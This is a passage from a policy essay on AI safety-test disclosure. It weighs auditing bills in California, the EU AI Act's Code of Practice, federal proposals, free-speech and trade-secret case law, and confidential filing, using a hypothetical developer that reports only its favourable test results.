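Industry groups object that auditors would have to make subjective judgements. At a hearing on AB 1405, Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce called the bill premature because AI auditing lacks objective standards and a professional framework for judging an auditor's quality. According to Citizen Portal, she warned that a register without clear standards would encourage inconsistent audits and create distrust. Various technology trade associations also opposed SB 813, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer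 Protection Committee.

The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) favours outside assessment in principle but accepts that it is notoriously difficult to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want them to. Two honest auditors could disagree about whether a model is safe enough, and a company that faces a penalty for the wrong answer has good reason to want a clear rule.

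Supporters reply that outside checks are necessary despite the difficulty. At the hearing, Rob Ellerveld of the Transparency Coalition compared AI audits to the audited financial statements that businesses rely on. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, said that the public can't expect the industry to "grade its own homework", according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. Financial auditors also make judgements, such as whether a customer will ever pay a debt, although they have had much longer to agree on how to make them.

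The objection is weakest when applied to selective disclosure. Whether Larkfield ran ten tests and reported three is a question of fact, though the safety of its model may be a matter of judgement. An auditor could check a published list against the company's records without giving an opinion on the model. Lawmakers could therefore require that check now and leave the question of safety until the standards improve.

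### The European Union's Code of Practice

European law gives the regulator more than any American state's law does. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. Signing is voluntary, but developers that don't sign must still meet the Act's requirements by other means. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused.

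A signatory must give the European Commission's AI Office a model report, normally by the time it releases the model in the EU. The report explains why the developer considers the risk acceptable and documents its evaluations. It must also include randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from those evaluations. Random selection stops an owner from illustrating a test with only its most reassuring conversations, but it doesn't reveal tests that the owner left out of the report.

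The Code also calls for qualified, independent outside evaluators, with two main exceptions. A developer doesn't need them if its model is similar to, or safer than, one that has already gone through the full process. It also doesn't need them if it searched early enough, with a public call for applicants, and found nobody suitable. The second exception is understandable because so few organisations can do the work, but a developer could make its search more likely to fail by offering unattractive terms. The model report must explain why the developer chose its evaluators or why it had none.

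The developer still chooses the evaluator under the Code. The AI Act goes further by allowing the Commission to evaluate a model, or appoint independent experts to do so, if the developer's information is insufficient. This is close to third-party commissioning. If the Commission used this power on Larkfield, its experts could choose the split-request test and would report to the Commission.

The Act gives the Commission enforcement powers over these models from 2 August 2026. Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for supplying incomplete or misleading information in response to a request. If Larkfield had a turnover of $2 billion, the maximum fine would be $60 million, which is 20 times the highest fine for a single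 violation in Illinois. Even so, it would deter concealment worth $50 million to the company only if the chance of detection were above 83%.

The public sees much less than the AI Office. Signatories have to publish summaries only where these are necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can remove sensitive commercial information.

### Federal bills and federal opposition to state laws

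The US Congress has not passed an equivalent law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals, each of which would create a Commerce Department regulator that could block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The draft SAFE AI Act would do the most to prevent selective disclosure, because it would place government evaluators inside AI companies, which would neither choose them nor pay their salaries directly. None of the three would override stronger state laws.

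The federal government may still challenge the state laws. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to contest state AI laws in court. The same order required the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state laws, including any that might unconstitutionally compel AI developers to disclose information. An executive order can't cancel a state statute, but lawsuits could delay one for years. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the state laws as an emerging patchwork, and developers have an interest in replacing them with one national rule.

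The state laws partly allow for such a rule. All three let a developer satisfy the state's incident-reporting duty by complying with an equivalent federal duty that the state has approved. Illinois also allows a federal regime to replace its whole Act, but only if that regime also requires independent audits at least as strict as the Act's. California's law does not apply where federal law overrides it.

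### Free speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to silence people or make them speak, and companies can invoke it too. Courts are more lenient towards rules that make a business disclose facts about what it sells.

The leading case is *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, but did not mention that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court held that the state could require him to say so, because the information was "purely factual and uncontroversial" and the requirement was reasonably related to preventing deception and not unduly burdensome. A rule that made Larkfield disclose its seven failures when it advertised its three passes would rest on much the same reasoning.

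In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Court declined to apply the lenient test to a California law that required licensed pregnancy centres, many of which opposed abortion, to tell patients about free or low-cost state services, including abortion. The Court found that this information was controversial and was not about the centres' own services, so the law had to meet a stricter test, which it probably failed.

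*X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) is closer to AI regulation because it concerned reports to a state. California required large social media companies to report how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation. A federal appeals court held that these requirements probably violated the First Amendment because they forced companies to express opinions on contested subjects. California later agreed not to enforce them.

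These cases suggest that the wording of a disclosure duty matters a great deal. A statement that a model failed seven of ten tests reports a fact about the company's own product, while a statement that the model poses a severe risk to society is a judgement the company may reject. SB 53 and its successors fall between these, since they require summaries of risk assessments but let each developer choose its own thresholds and wording. That freedom makes the laws easier to defend in court but the summaries less informative. A duty to report the number of tests, the pass marks and the scores would be more useful to readers and should be at least as easy to defend.

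Lawyers for the industry could argue that a safety test builds in contested views about what counts as harmful, so that even a score is not a neutral fact. They could also argue that reporting thousands of informal runs is too burdensome, though a rule that accepted totals would largely avoid this. An objection to the rule's safety purpose would probably be weaker. In *CTIA v. City of Berkeley* (2019), the appeals court that later decided *X Corp.* allowed a city to make shops tell customers about federal guidelines on radiation from mobile phones. It held that the lenient test can apply even when a rule's aim is something other than preventing deception.

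Elon Musk's company xAI is testing these limits by challenging a separate California law that requires developers to publish documentation about the data they used to train their models. xAI sued in December 2025, arguing that the law compelled its speech and would destroy its trade secrets. In March 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued. That refusal doesn't decide whether the law is constitutional, and a duty to describe training data raises greater secrecy problems than a duty to count tests.

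### Trade secrets and dangerous details

The Constitution also bars the government from taking private property without compensation, and a trade secret can count as property. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a pesticide maker objected to the release of health and safety data it had submitted to the Environmental Protection Agency. The Supreme Court held that releasing the data could be a taking if the company had submitted it while the law promised confidentiality. The company had no such claim over data it submitted after Congress had made clear that the agency could release it.

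Lawmakers are therefore in a stronger position if they announce in advance what they will publish, but this doesn't always protect them. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that would have let the state publish the ingredients of each brand of cigarettes. But a list of ingredients is close to a recipe. If Larkfield had to disclose that its model failed seven of ten tests, a competitor would learn little about how the model was built. The details of a test could reveal more, such as an unreleased feature or a new way of getting hidden abilities out of a model.

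Some details would also be dangerous to publish. The three state laws allow a developer to redact what is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must keep the original text for five years and, as far as the same concerns permit, describe each redaction and the reason for it, so that readers can at least see that something is missing.

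An owner may never need to redact anything. Larkfield, for example, writes its own summary and can leave an awkward detail out of the first draft. Nothing then shows that the detail is missing, and the duty to keep redacted text doesn't apply. The protection against excessive redaction would work much better if the law first specified what an unredacted report must contain.

### Public disclosure and confidential filing

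A confidential report to a regulator avoids some of these problems. Larkfield could hand over the prompts from its weapon test without helping an attacker, and trade secrets would keep most of their value. The company would also have less reason to fear losing customers by being candid. A regulator that received reports from every developer could compare them and notice, for example, that one company never reported a failure on a test that most of its rivals found difficult.

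The public would have to trust the regulator to read the reports and act on them. The FDA had the records of the unfavourable antidepressant trials, but few doctors knew about them. An AI regulator with too few experts could easily end up in the same position, and a government that wanted to favour a company could ignore a bad report without anyone noticing.

The American states already use confidential filing for models that a developer runs only inside the company. A large developer must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, and these summaries are exempt from freedom of information requests. They could reveal dangers that a transparency report would miss, because that report is due only when the developer releases a model to others. But here too the state gets only a summary in the developer's words. The developer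 doesn't have to provide the complete record, even though confidentiality would make it easier to share.

The states will also publish little of what they receive. Each must produce an annual report on critical safety incidents, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. The information in these reports must be anonymous and combined across companies, so a hospital choosing between Larkfield and a rival could not use them to compare the two.

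The regulator can receive more of the record than the public does. Larkfield could file every test result, prompt and transcript with the regulator but publish only the number of tests, the danger each one covered and whether the model passed. The regulator could check a random sample of the published entries against the full files.
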